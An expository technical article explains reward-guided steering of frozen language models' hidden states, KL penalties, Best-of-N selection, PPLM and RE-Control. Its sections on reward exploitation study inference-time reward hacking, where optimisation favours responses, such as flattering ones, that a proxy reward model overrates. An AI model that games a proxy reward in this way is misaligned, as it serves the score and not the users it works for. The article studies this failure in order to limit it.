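# Reward-guided steering of language models' hidden states, and the KL penalty that limits the damage

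## Steering a frozen model towards a reward

Reward-guided steering changes what a language model writes while the model is running. The model is frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change. A search procedure adds small vectors to the numbers that the model computes internally, scores the resulting text with a separate evaluator, and adjusts the vectors to raise the score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a model to a reward, changes the parameters instead and needs a new run for each objective. Steering suits rewards that differ between users, change over time, or can only come from a black-box evaluator. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses these cases. A strong push can ruin the text, however, or raise the score without improving the response. Several methods therefore penalize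 disturbing the model, and they measure the disturbance by KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

### From hidden state to next token

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position $t$, its layers turn the prompt and the text so far into a hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. These models are transformers, which pass a running vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer adds to this vector the output of an attention block, which draws on earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which uses only the current position. The pre-logit state $h_t$ is the last hidden state before the model scores the vocabulary.

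The scoring is the job of the output head, a single linear layer with a weight matrix $W$ and an offset $b$. It gives every token in the vocabulary one score, its logit:

$$z = W h_t + b$$

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token with logit 2 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as a token with logit 0, and adding 5 to every logit doesn't change any token's probability. So a steering vector that raised all logits equally would have no effect, however long it was.

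A steering vector is a vector added to a model's hidden state to change what the model writes. In the best-known method, a researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, for instance safe ones and malicious ones, averages the hidden states within each set, and takes the difference between the averages. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the intervention as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is that difference and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The same $v$ is used for every prompt. Reward-guided methods also add vectors to hidden states, but instead of comparing example sets, they search for vectors that increase a reward on the current prompt. They often use a separate vector $u_t$ for each position.

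The reward is a number that an evaluator gives a response only after it is complete. Often the evaluator is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts a human would prefer. The evaluator can also be an ordinary program. For coding problems, Entesari and colleagues use the fraction of unit tests that the generated code passes as the reward. Unit tests provide no gradient for determining which logit to raise.

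### Before the output head or at a middle layer

It makes a large difference where the vector goes in. Adding $u_t$ to the pre-logit state gives

$$W(h_t + u_t) + b = (W h_t + b) + W u_t$$

so all that happens at position $t$ is that each logit moves by its entry in $W u_t$. The layers below the head never see the change. When the model goes on to position $t+1$, it computes $h_{t+1}$ from the text alone, with its ordinary machinery, and a vector at position 10 can influence position 11 only by changing which token ends up at position 10. Two runs that happen to have produced the same text so far therefore have exactly the same pre-logit state, whatever vectors came before. This separation is also what makes the method cheap to optimise, since working out how $u_t$ affects the logits takes a multiplication by $W$ and no backward pass through the transformer.

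Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FishBack* that most activation steering happens at intermediate layers. There the remaining layers transform the change before it reaches the output head, and the same push can move the logits quite differently in different contexts. The change also affects attention. An attention block compares the current token's "query" with the "keys" of earlier tokens and mixes in their "values" accordingly. The model caches these keys and values for later use. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that a shift in the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs. Later tokens then attend to altered keys and values even if the text has not changed.

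*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) describes the effect of steering hidden states as spreading "vertically" through the later layers and "horizontally" into future tokens. If the intervention is repeated at every token, small changes can compound. Steering a middle layer affects more of the computation than shifting the logits does, so its side effects are harder to predict.

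### The objective and its ideal solution

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of possible responses $y$, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. Here $P$ belongs to the steered model and $Q$ to the reference model, the same model without steering, so the divergence is large when the steered model often writes responses that the reference model almost never would. It increases fairly little when the steered model merely stops writing some of the reference model's responses.

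Token-level KL is the divergence for a single next token after a given text. Sequence-level KL is the divergence for whole responses, which equals the token-level KL summed over all positions and averaged over responses that the steered model writes.

Nearly all of the theory starts from one objective. Among distributions $q$ over responses, find the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

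where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's distribution and $\lambda$ the penalty weight. The weight is a price: it sets how much reward a change must bring in to justify one unit of divergence. If $q$ may be any distribution whatever, the answer has a closed form:

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that $q^*$ maximizes the objective by rewriting it as $\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only at $q = q^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces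 the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s.

In a small example, three possible responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and their probabilities under the reference model are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the worst response is the most likely. At $\lambda = 1$, the multipliers for these probabilities are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing them by their total of 2.15 gives the new distribution. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the multipliers are 1, about 55 and about 2,981.

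| Response | Reward | Reference model | Ideal, λ = 1 | Ideal, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5.2% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 94.6% |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

If the steered model wrote C every time, the reward would be 2 and the divergence $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. At $\lambda = 1$ the objective would be −0.30, which is worse than leaving the model alone (0.50). At $\lambda = 0.25$ it would be 1.42, just short of the best possible 1.44. With no penalty, always writing C scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, in general, maximising reward alone puts all probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect.

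### Why steering vectors fall short of the ideal

Sampling from $q^*$ is hard, although we have a formula for it. Drawing a single next token correctly requires weighing every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). The constant $Z$ is hard even to estimate, because it also sums over all responses (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025, *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*).

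Besides these computational problems, Entesari and colleagues note that $q^*$ in general lies outside the set of distributions that steering vectors can produce, so even unlimited computation would not let steering match it exactly. One reason is that a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot set the logits of a much larger vocabulary independently of one another. The other is that $u_t$ is the same whatever text came before it, while the ideal adjustment depends on that text.

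A toy case shows how much this can lower the objective. Each response has two words, the first "yes" or "no" and the second "thanks" or "sorry", and the reference model gives each of the four combinations 25%. "Yes thanks" and "no sorry" earn a reward of 1, and the two mismatches earn 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ideal distribution gives each matching pair about 44%, for an expected reward of 0.88 and an objective of 0.72. Steering before the output head cannot produce this distribution. The vector at the second position shifts the logits of "thanks" and "sorry" by the same amounts whichever word came first, so the two words stay independent. Steering can therefore only produce more matches by favouring one matching pair over the other three combinations. At this penalty weight, the KL penalty for doing so outweighs the added reward, and no choice of vectors beats the objective of 0.50 that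 the reference model gets without steering. At a lower weight, the best vectors put most of the probability on one of the two good responses and little on the other.

A vector at a middle layer is somewhat more flexible, because the remaining layers may turn the same vector into different logit shifts after different words. But a few thousand numbers per position still cannot encode a separate value for every possible text. At best, steering can produce the reachable distribution closest to $q^*$. By the rewriting used in the proof above, maximising the penalised objective over steering vectors is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u \,\|\, q^*)$, where $\pi_u$ is the steered model's distribution.

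### Why a penalty is wanted at all

Korbak and colleagues' argument about collapse matters most to someone who wants varied responses. A steering search typically returns one response per prompt, and they grant that in tasks such as translation or summarisation, arguably only the single best output matters. If loss of variety were the only harm, the KL penalty might be unnecessary.

A more immediate worry is oversteering, which means steering so strongly that the text gets worse. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) explains that a shifted hidden state may no longer resemble the states that the model has learned to decode fluently. As the steering gets stronger, this drift shows up as repetition and higher perplexity (the text becomes less predictable by ordinary standards). In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which compared steering with prompting across many behaviours, the score for linguistic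 coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how the damage depends on the steering strength $\alpha$. They steered models of widely varying size towards 12 concepts, such as "joy" and "evil", and recorded how well the steered models still predicted a million tokens of web text. Near zero strength, the loss rises with the square of $\alpha$, so a small $\alpha$ raises it very little, and doubling $\alpha$ roughly quadruples the increase. The same local quadratic shape lets later methods replace KL divergence with a simpler expression built on the Fisher matrix. At very high strength, the loss levels off because the model's final normalisation step keeps little more than the direction of the steering vector, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. If the vector is instead added just before the output head, no normalisation follows,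 so the logit shifts keep growing with the vector and the probability concentrates on the few tokens with the largest entries in $W u_t$.

Steering could still improve the answer to a particular prompt, even if it always hurts overall performance, as they conclude. Training had already fitted the unsteered model to predict this general kind of text, so almost any change to its hidden states will make its predictions worse. The experiments also used fixed concept vectors at hidden layers. Judging from these results, vectors found by a reward search can probably oversteer too, but the experiments didn't test them.

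Reward exploitation is a different failure, and it can occur even in fluent text. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, so a search for high scores will also find responses that the model overrates. Suppose that response C in the table is only flattering and deserves 0, though the reward model gives it 2. The true expected reward is then 0.30 for the reference model, 0.38 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.05 at $\lambda = 0.25$, while the expected score from the reward model rises from 0.50 to 1.94. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as this pattern, in which the true reward falls beyond some threshold while the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising. They prove that for a class of methods that includes Best-of-N (sample N responses and keep the one with the highest reward), the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.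 Steered distributions need not belong to that class, so a single turning point is a reasonable expectation for them but isn't guaranteed.

Evidence from training suggests that the KL penalty does not cure exploitation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against an imperfect proxy of it. In their reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that a model could reach at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. If steering behaves likewise, a penalty helps against exploitation mainly by stopping the search earlier, and someone still has to choose a $\lambda$ that stops it at the right point.

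## Best-of-N: choosing among samples without steering

Best-of-N draws N complete responses from the reference model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest reward. It requires no gradients or access to hidden states. Like steering, it is used to get a high reward on the current prompt, but it leaves the model unchanged, so steering is worth using only if it has some advantage over this baseline.

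Best-of-N is hard to beat because every candidate is ordinary text from the reference model. Selection can't cause oversteering, and at worst it returns a clumsy response that the reference model would sometimes have written anyway.

Selection does change how often each response comes out. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities from the fact that the winner is no better than a given response only if all N samples are no better than it. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With N = 4, A comes out only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. C comes out if at least one sample is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

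### How far selection moves the distribution

The usual formula for the sequence-level KL of Best-of-N follows from ranking the responses. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that a given response beats. If ties never occur and no single response has a noticeable probability, $u$ takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often. The largest of N such values has density $N u^{N-1}$, so Best-of-N makes a response of rank $u$ that many times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that Best-of-N returns. Under that density the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, which gives

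$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 256 this comes to about 4.55 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and for N = 1,024 to about 5.93, so quadrupling the number of samples adds only about 1.4 nats. The formula does not include the length of the response or the reward.

Many papers have treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, because real responses are discrete and the same text can turn up several times among the N samples. Choosing between two copies of one text changes nothing, whereas the derivation above assumes that one of them always ranks higher. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Best-of-N returns the bad output with probability $1/2^N$, so the distribution approaches "always the good output", whose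 divergence from the reference is log 2, or about 0.69. The true value never exceeds that, while the formula grows without limit. The same thing happens to the three responses:

| N | A | B | C | Expected reward | True KL | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 13% | 53% | 34% | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.03% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.84 |
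| 256 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | 4.55 |

The formula's error hardly matters for long responses. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most likely response, and any particular text of several hundred tokens usually has a tiny probability. But when they sampled short factual answers from Google's Gemma 9B, with prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at N of about 20. Published curves that plot reward against this formula therefore, if anything, understate the reward Best-of-N achieves at a given KL divergence.

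### Nearly the best win rate for its divergence

The win rate is the probability that a method's response scores higher than a fresh response from the reference model, with ties counting as half. Best-of-N draws N samples and its opponent draws one. Without ties, each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best, so Best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1), which is 80% at N = 4 and 99.6% at N = 256. Ties lower this figure. In the two-output example, the win rate levels off at 75%, because the reference model also produces the good output half the time.

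*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate any method can achieve at the same divergence as Best-of-N. A method's win rate is the average rank $u$ of its responses, so the problem is the penalised objective from before with $u$ in place of the reward. The solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where the constant $c$ depends on the permitted divergence. Best-of-N multiplies by $N u^{N-1}$ instead, which gives nearly the same win rate. The gap is largest at N = 2, where Best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum about 67.6%, and it shrinks as N grows.

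This result rests on assumptions that may not hold in a steering experiment. Gui and colleagues treat the responses as a continuum in which no two have the same reward. With unit tests, many different programs pass all the tests and many others pass none, so ties are common. The theorem also assumes that the same reward is used to select a response and to evaluate it, so it does not cover errors in a reward model. Finally, it concerns win rate rather than expected reward. Gui and colleagues chose win rate because preference comparisons reveal only the order of the responses, so any rescaling of the reward that keeps this order would fit the data equally well. But a user whose reward is the fraction of tests passed also cares how large that fraction is.

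In some cases, Best-of-N also comes close to the highest expected reward possible at its divergence. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no distribution within a divergence $D$ of the reference can raise the expected reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a bound of this form in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. At the divergence of Best-of-256, the limit is a gain of about 3.0 standard deviations, and Best-of-256 gains about 2.8. For N = 1,024, the limit is about 3.4 and the gain is about 3.2. In the three-response example, Best-of-4 earns 1.21, and the ideal distribution $q^*$ with the same divergence would earn about 1.26.

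Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the divergence between the Best-of-N distribution and $q^*$, divided by response length, goes to zero as responses grow longer. They assume that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens and that the reward is a sum of local terms. A reward model that scores whole responses need not produce such a sum. In the theorem, N also grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens takes about 22,000 samples, and one of 200 tokens takes almost 500 million.

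### What more samples cost

These results all measure efficiency per unit of KL. Best-of-N is much less efficient in the number of samples it needs, which matters to someone waiting for an answer. Its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so large gains require a great many samples. If rewards stayed normally distributed far into the tail, a gain of five standard deviations would require at least 12.5 nats of KL by any method, and Best-of-N would need about two million samples to achieve that gain.

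A method that is more efficient per sample can be less efficient per nat. Beirami and colleagues compare Best-of-N with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until a response reaches a set reward. If one response in eight is good enough, rewind-and-repeat needs eight samples on average and has a win rate of about 94%, against 89% for Best-of-8. But its divergence is 2.08 nats, while that of Best-of-8 is at most 1.20. Lowering the reward threshold until rewind-and-repeat also has a divergence of 1.20 nats reduces its win rate to 85%, below that of Best-of-8.

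Steering's claimed advantage over Best-of-N is higher reward per sample. Best-of-N draws every sample from the same distribution, regardless of how earlier samples scored, so a response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts has about a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,024 samples. Entesari and colleagues instead use the rewards of earlier rollouts to adjust the steering vectors, so that later rollouts come from a better distribution. AISP, the importance-sampling method of Kanai and colleagues, also works in rounds, though in one limit it becomes Best-of-N.

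A search with K rollouts in each of S steps has the same sampling budget as Best-of-N with N = K × S, but it can't run all the rollouts at once because each step needs the scores from the previous step. The number of rollouts also doesn't limit a steered model's divergence, so researchers have to measure it. Whether steering does better than Best-of-N at an equal budget depends on how quickly the search finds good vectors, so it can't be inferred from the near-optimality of Best-of-N.

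### When the reward model is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reward measures exactly what the user wants. A learned reward model only approximates this, so each extra sample is also another chance of reward exploitation, where the chosen response scores well without being what the user wants.

The classic measurements come from 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. For the Best-of-N experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton selected responses by the score of a proxy and recorded the gold score of the winners. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold score first rose and then fell, following

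$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. By this formula the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at four times the divergence of the peak the whole gain is gone. They had settled on the formula using N up to about 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance.

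Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing from more samples would keep raising the gold score, though by less than it would without the noise. The decline must therefore come from another kind of error, such as large overestimates of a few rare responses.

Their results also cast doubt on KL as a common scale for different methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL than Best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation and over-optimisation. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score. A change can raise the KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised, advice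 that also applies to comparisons between steering and Best-of-N.

Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192, and tested how much the proxy's training data matters. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score over all values of N. This peak rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons used in training. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

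According to their theory, the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Since the divergence of Best-of-N is about log N − 1, N can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. However, the theory does not directly give a value for N, and finding the peaks in the experiment requires the gold scores.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a larger N does harm. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary samples from the reference model. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the true reward of Best-of-N falls short of that of a good comparison distribution by at most

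$$\frac{\text{coverage}}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

Coverage here is large when the comparison distribution gives high probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces. The first term shrinks with N because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because Best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns can be up to N times the error on ordinary samples. On a reward scale from 0 to 1 with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and ignoring constants, the second term is 0.2 at N = 100 and reaches 1, the full range of the scale, at N = 2,500.

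This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the loss does grow at this rate. Even with the best N, the loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where a better algorithm would achieve $\varepsilon$. Accuracy also rose and then fell as N grew when Best-of-N was used with an open reward model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A user cannot directly tell where the decline starts for a given prompt.

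### Softer selection

Best-of-N has a single setting, N, which controls both how many responses it samples and how strongly the scores affect its choice. Soft Best-of-N controls these separately. It draws N responses, then picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. A very small $\lambda$ gives ordinary Best-of-N, and a very large one gives the reference model's distribution. As N grows at a fixed $\lambda$, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the ideal distribution $q^*$ with penalty weight $\lambda$.

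Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ the divergence is at most

$$\log \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-R_{\max}/\lambda}}$$

This bound never exceeds $R_{\max}/\lambda$, however large N becomes, so drawing more samples no longer increases the pressure on the reward model without limit. With $R_{\max}/\lambda = 2$, for example, the bound is 1.98 nats at N = 256.

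Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection on a 1-billion-parameter model's responses to prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour, using a language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, performance declined at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline. In their theory, too, softening can help when the reward model is wrong, but ordinary Best-of-N has the better guarantee when the reward model is perfect. These theoretical results compare upper bounds and don't determine which $\lambda$ to choose.

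Huang and colleagues change the penalty. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, also reweights samples from the reference model, but a response's weight grows linearly with its score above a threshold and is zero below it. The exponential weights of $q^*$ grow much faster. For any fixed setting of the penalty, the guarantee on true reward holds for every sufficiently large N. On GSM8K, the algorithm's accuracy did not decline as Best-of-N's did.

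The straight-line weights come from replacing KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a response that is now a thousand times likelier contributes only 6.9. The χ² divergence is based on the average of the ratio itself, so the same response contributes 1,000. It therefore penalizes large boosts to rare, overrated responses far more strongly. Huang and colleagues point to an earlier proof that $q^*$ can miss their guarantee whatever the penalty weight. Steering with a KL penalty also targets $q^*$, so even a perfect search for steering vectors would not fix this weakness.

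## PPLM, RE-Control and GGRO: following a gradient during generation

Best-of-N samples complete responses and uses a score only to choose among them. If the score is a smooth function of the model's hidden states, its gradient gives, for each number in a hidden state, the rate at which the score would change if that number increased slightly. A search can then move the state in the direction that raises the score fastest.

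A reward model scores complete responses, but a steering method has to change the hidden state before the rest of the response is written. PPLM replaces the reward with a simple score for the next token. RE-Control trains a small network to predict the final reward from the current state. GGRO lets the model finish a short segment, scores it, and then goes back and changes how the segment starts.

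### PPLM: editing stored keys and values

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steers a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 towards a topic or a sentiment. It scores text with an attribute model $p(a \mid x)$, which estimates the probability that a text $x$ has an attribute $a$. For a topic, the attribute model is a list of words, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives those words as the next token. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier on GPT-2's hidden states, with about a thousand parameters per attribute.

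PPLM's target distribution is $p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$. This is the ideal distribution $q^*$ from the first section, with $\log p(a \mid x)$ as the reward and a penalty weight of 1. PPLM only approximates it, because it generates the text one token at a time.

At each position, GPT-2 has stored the keys and values of all earlier tokens. PPLM edits this store, $H_t$, because the earlier text can influence later predictions only through it. A forward pass gives the next-token distribution and the attribute score, and a backward pass through GPT-2 gives the gradient of that score. PPLM then updates a change $\Delta H_t$, which starts at zero:

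$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\|\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)\|^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ controls how much the gradient's length affects the size of each update. At $\gamma = 1$ every step has the same length. After 3 to 10 updates, another forward pass with the edited keys and values gives a new distribution $\tilde p$ for the next token.

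The sentiment classifier has to score the text including the next token, but picking a token is a discrete choice with no gradient. Dathathri and colleagues therefore feed the model an average of all token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. This makes the gradient slightly wrong but keeps it computable.

Unrestrained updates soon lead to improbable text that the attribute model wrongly scores highly. PPLM has two safeguards against this. The first is a KL term: each update also reduces the divergence between the edited and the original next-token distributions. Its weight is usually 0.01, a hundredth of the weight implied by the target distribution, so one nat of divergence offsets a gain of only 0.01 in the attribute's log-probability. The KL term also has no effect on the first update, because the divergence starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. The small number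 of updates probably restrains the model at least as much as the KL term does.

The second safeguard mixes the edited distribution with the original one, $p$:

$$p_{\text{final}} \propto \tilde p^{\,g}\, p^{\,1-g}$$

with $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95. This amounts to a weighted average of the two sets of logits. Suppose the edit has raised a token from 0.1% to 50% and left the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged. At $g = 0.9$, mixing brings the token back down to about 33%. A token that the original model considers nearly impossible therefore stays harder to reach, however strongly the attribute model favours it.

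Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants to separate the effect of steering from that of selection. For selection, a form of Best-of-N, they sampled several texts, discarded repetitive ones, and kept the one with the best attribute score. Human annotators judged whether each text had the attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
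|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Selection only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering and selection | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Selection alone does little to control topic. GPT-2 rarely writes about a subject like space after an unrelated opening, so there is seldom a good sample to select. It often writes positive or negative text, however, so selection alone controls sentiment as well as steering alone does, and the text is much more fluent. Combining the two methods works far better than using either alone, because steering makes good samples more common and selection picks them out.

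The sentiment results also cast doubt on perplexity, a popular automatic check of fluency. Steering alone cut human-rated fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, but perplexity under a second language model barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8. The results also don't show how much the KL term contributes, because none of the four variants removes it.

Weighted decoding, which raises the probabilities of the listed words directly at the output, produced on-topic text 35.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for steering with selection. Editing the keys and values also made related words that were not on the list more likely, such as "philosophers" in a text about science. Changing the output directly does not have this effect. However, editing the keys and values takes more computation, because every update requires a backward pass through the language model.

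### RE-Control: predicting the final reward

PPLM scores the text only up to the next token or so, but a topic word that scores well now can lead to a poor response later. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, address this with control theory. They treat the language model as a dynamical system whose state changes step by step according to a rule and some randomness. The state consists of the stored keys and values and the pre-logit state $h_t$, just before the output head. The randomness comes from sampling the next token, and the control is a vector added to the state. The theory allows control of the keys and values too, but in their experiments they steer only $h_t$.

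What the controller needs at each position is the expected final reward if the model continues from here. A function that gives this number is called a value function. To train one, Kong and colleagues sample a single response for each training prompt, score it with a reward model, and record the pre-logit state at every position. The value function $V$ is a network of two or three layers, and it learns to satisfy the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the value of the state after it. When the only reward comes at the end, the equation reduces to

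$$V(h_T) = R(y), \qquad V(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(h_{t+1})\right]$$

where $T$ is the last position. If half of all continuations from some point earn a reward of 4 and the other half earn 0, the value there is 2. If the next word settles the matter in favour of the good half, the value jumps to 4. One response per prompt shows only one of the possible continuations, but similar states recur across prompts, and training on squared error makes the network average over them.

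During generation, the steering vector starts at zero at every position and climbs the value function:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha \nabla V(h_t + u_t)$$

After $n$ updates, the output head turns $h_t + u_t$ into next-token probabilities and the model samples a token. The gradient passes only through the small value network, so the updates need much less compute than PPLM's.

The steering vector can affect the final reward only through the next token, but the method's update doesn't calculate that effect. It moves $h_t$ towards states that $V$ rates highly, assuming they will also lead to better tokens. $V$ was trained only on states from the unsteered model, so its estimates for edited states may be wrong, and gradient ascent will push $h_t$ towards states that $V$ overrates. $V$ also predicts the reward as if the model will continue unsteered, but the method steers every token. The usual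 remedy in control theory is to retrain the value function on the steered system and repeat. Kong and colleagues do one round and leave further rounds to future work.

RE-Control has no KL penalty. Kong and colleagues keep the control signal small through the step size $\alpha$ and the number of updates $n$. For the chat model Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, they used a step size of 0.5 and 30 updates. For Falcon-7B, they used a step size of 0.2 and 200 updates.

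These settings limit the length of the steering vector, but length is only loosely related to the vector's effect on the text. Even a long vector changes nothing if it raises all logits equally. The later Fisher penalties instead measure the vector's effect on the next-token distribution.

Kong and colleagues chose both settings on 1,000 validation prompts by maximising the sum of average reward, diversity (how little the text repeats itself) and coherence (how closely the response relates to the prompt). These measures have very different scales. In their comparison with fine-tuning, RE-Control scored 6.21 for average reward, 0.82 for diversity and 0.58 for coherence. At those values, an extra 1.5 points of reward would outweigh losing all diversity and coherence, so maximising the sum does little to prevent oversteering.

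As the step size increased, the reward rose and then fell. As the number of updates increased, it rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero. Someone watching only the reward could have mistaken the second rise for progress.

RE-Control also needs a lot of data, even though it leaves the language model unchanged. Before it can steer, it needs a sampled response and a reward score for each training prompt. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training examples, and SHP, a collection of rated Reddit answers, has 349,000. RE-Control doesn't need the reward's gradient, so a black-box evaluator would work. But each new reward requires new scores and a new value function, even if the old responses can be reused. This reduces steering's advantage for rewards that differ between users or change often.

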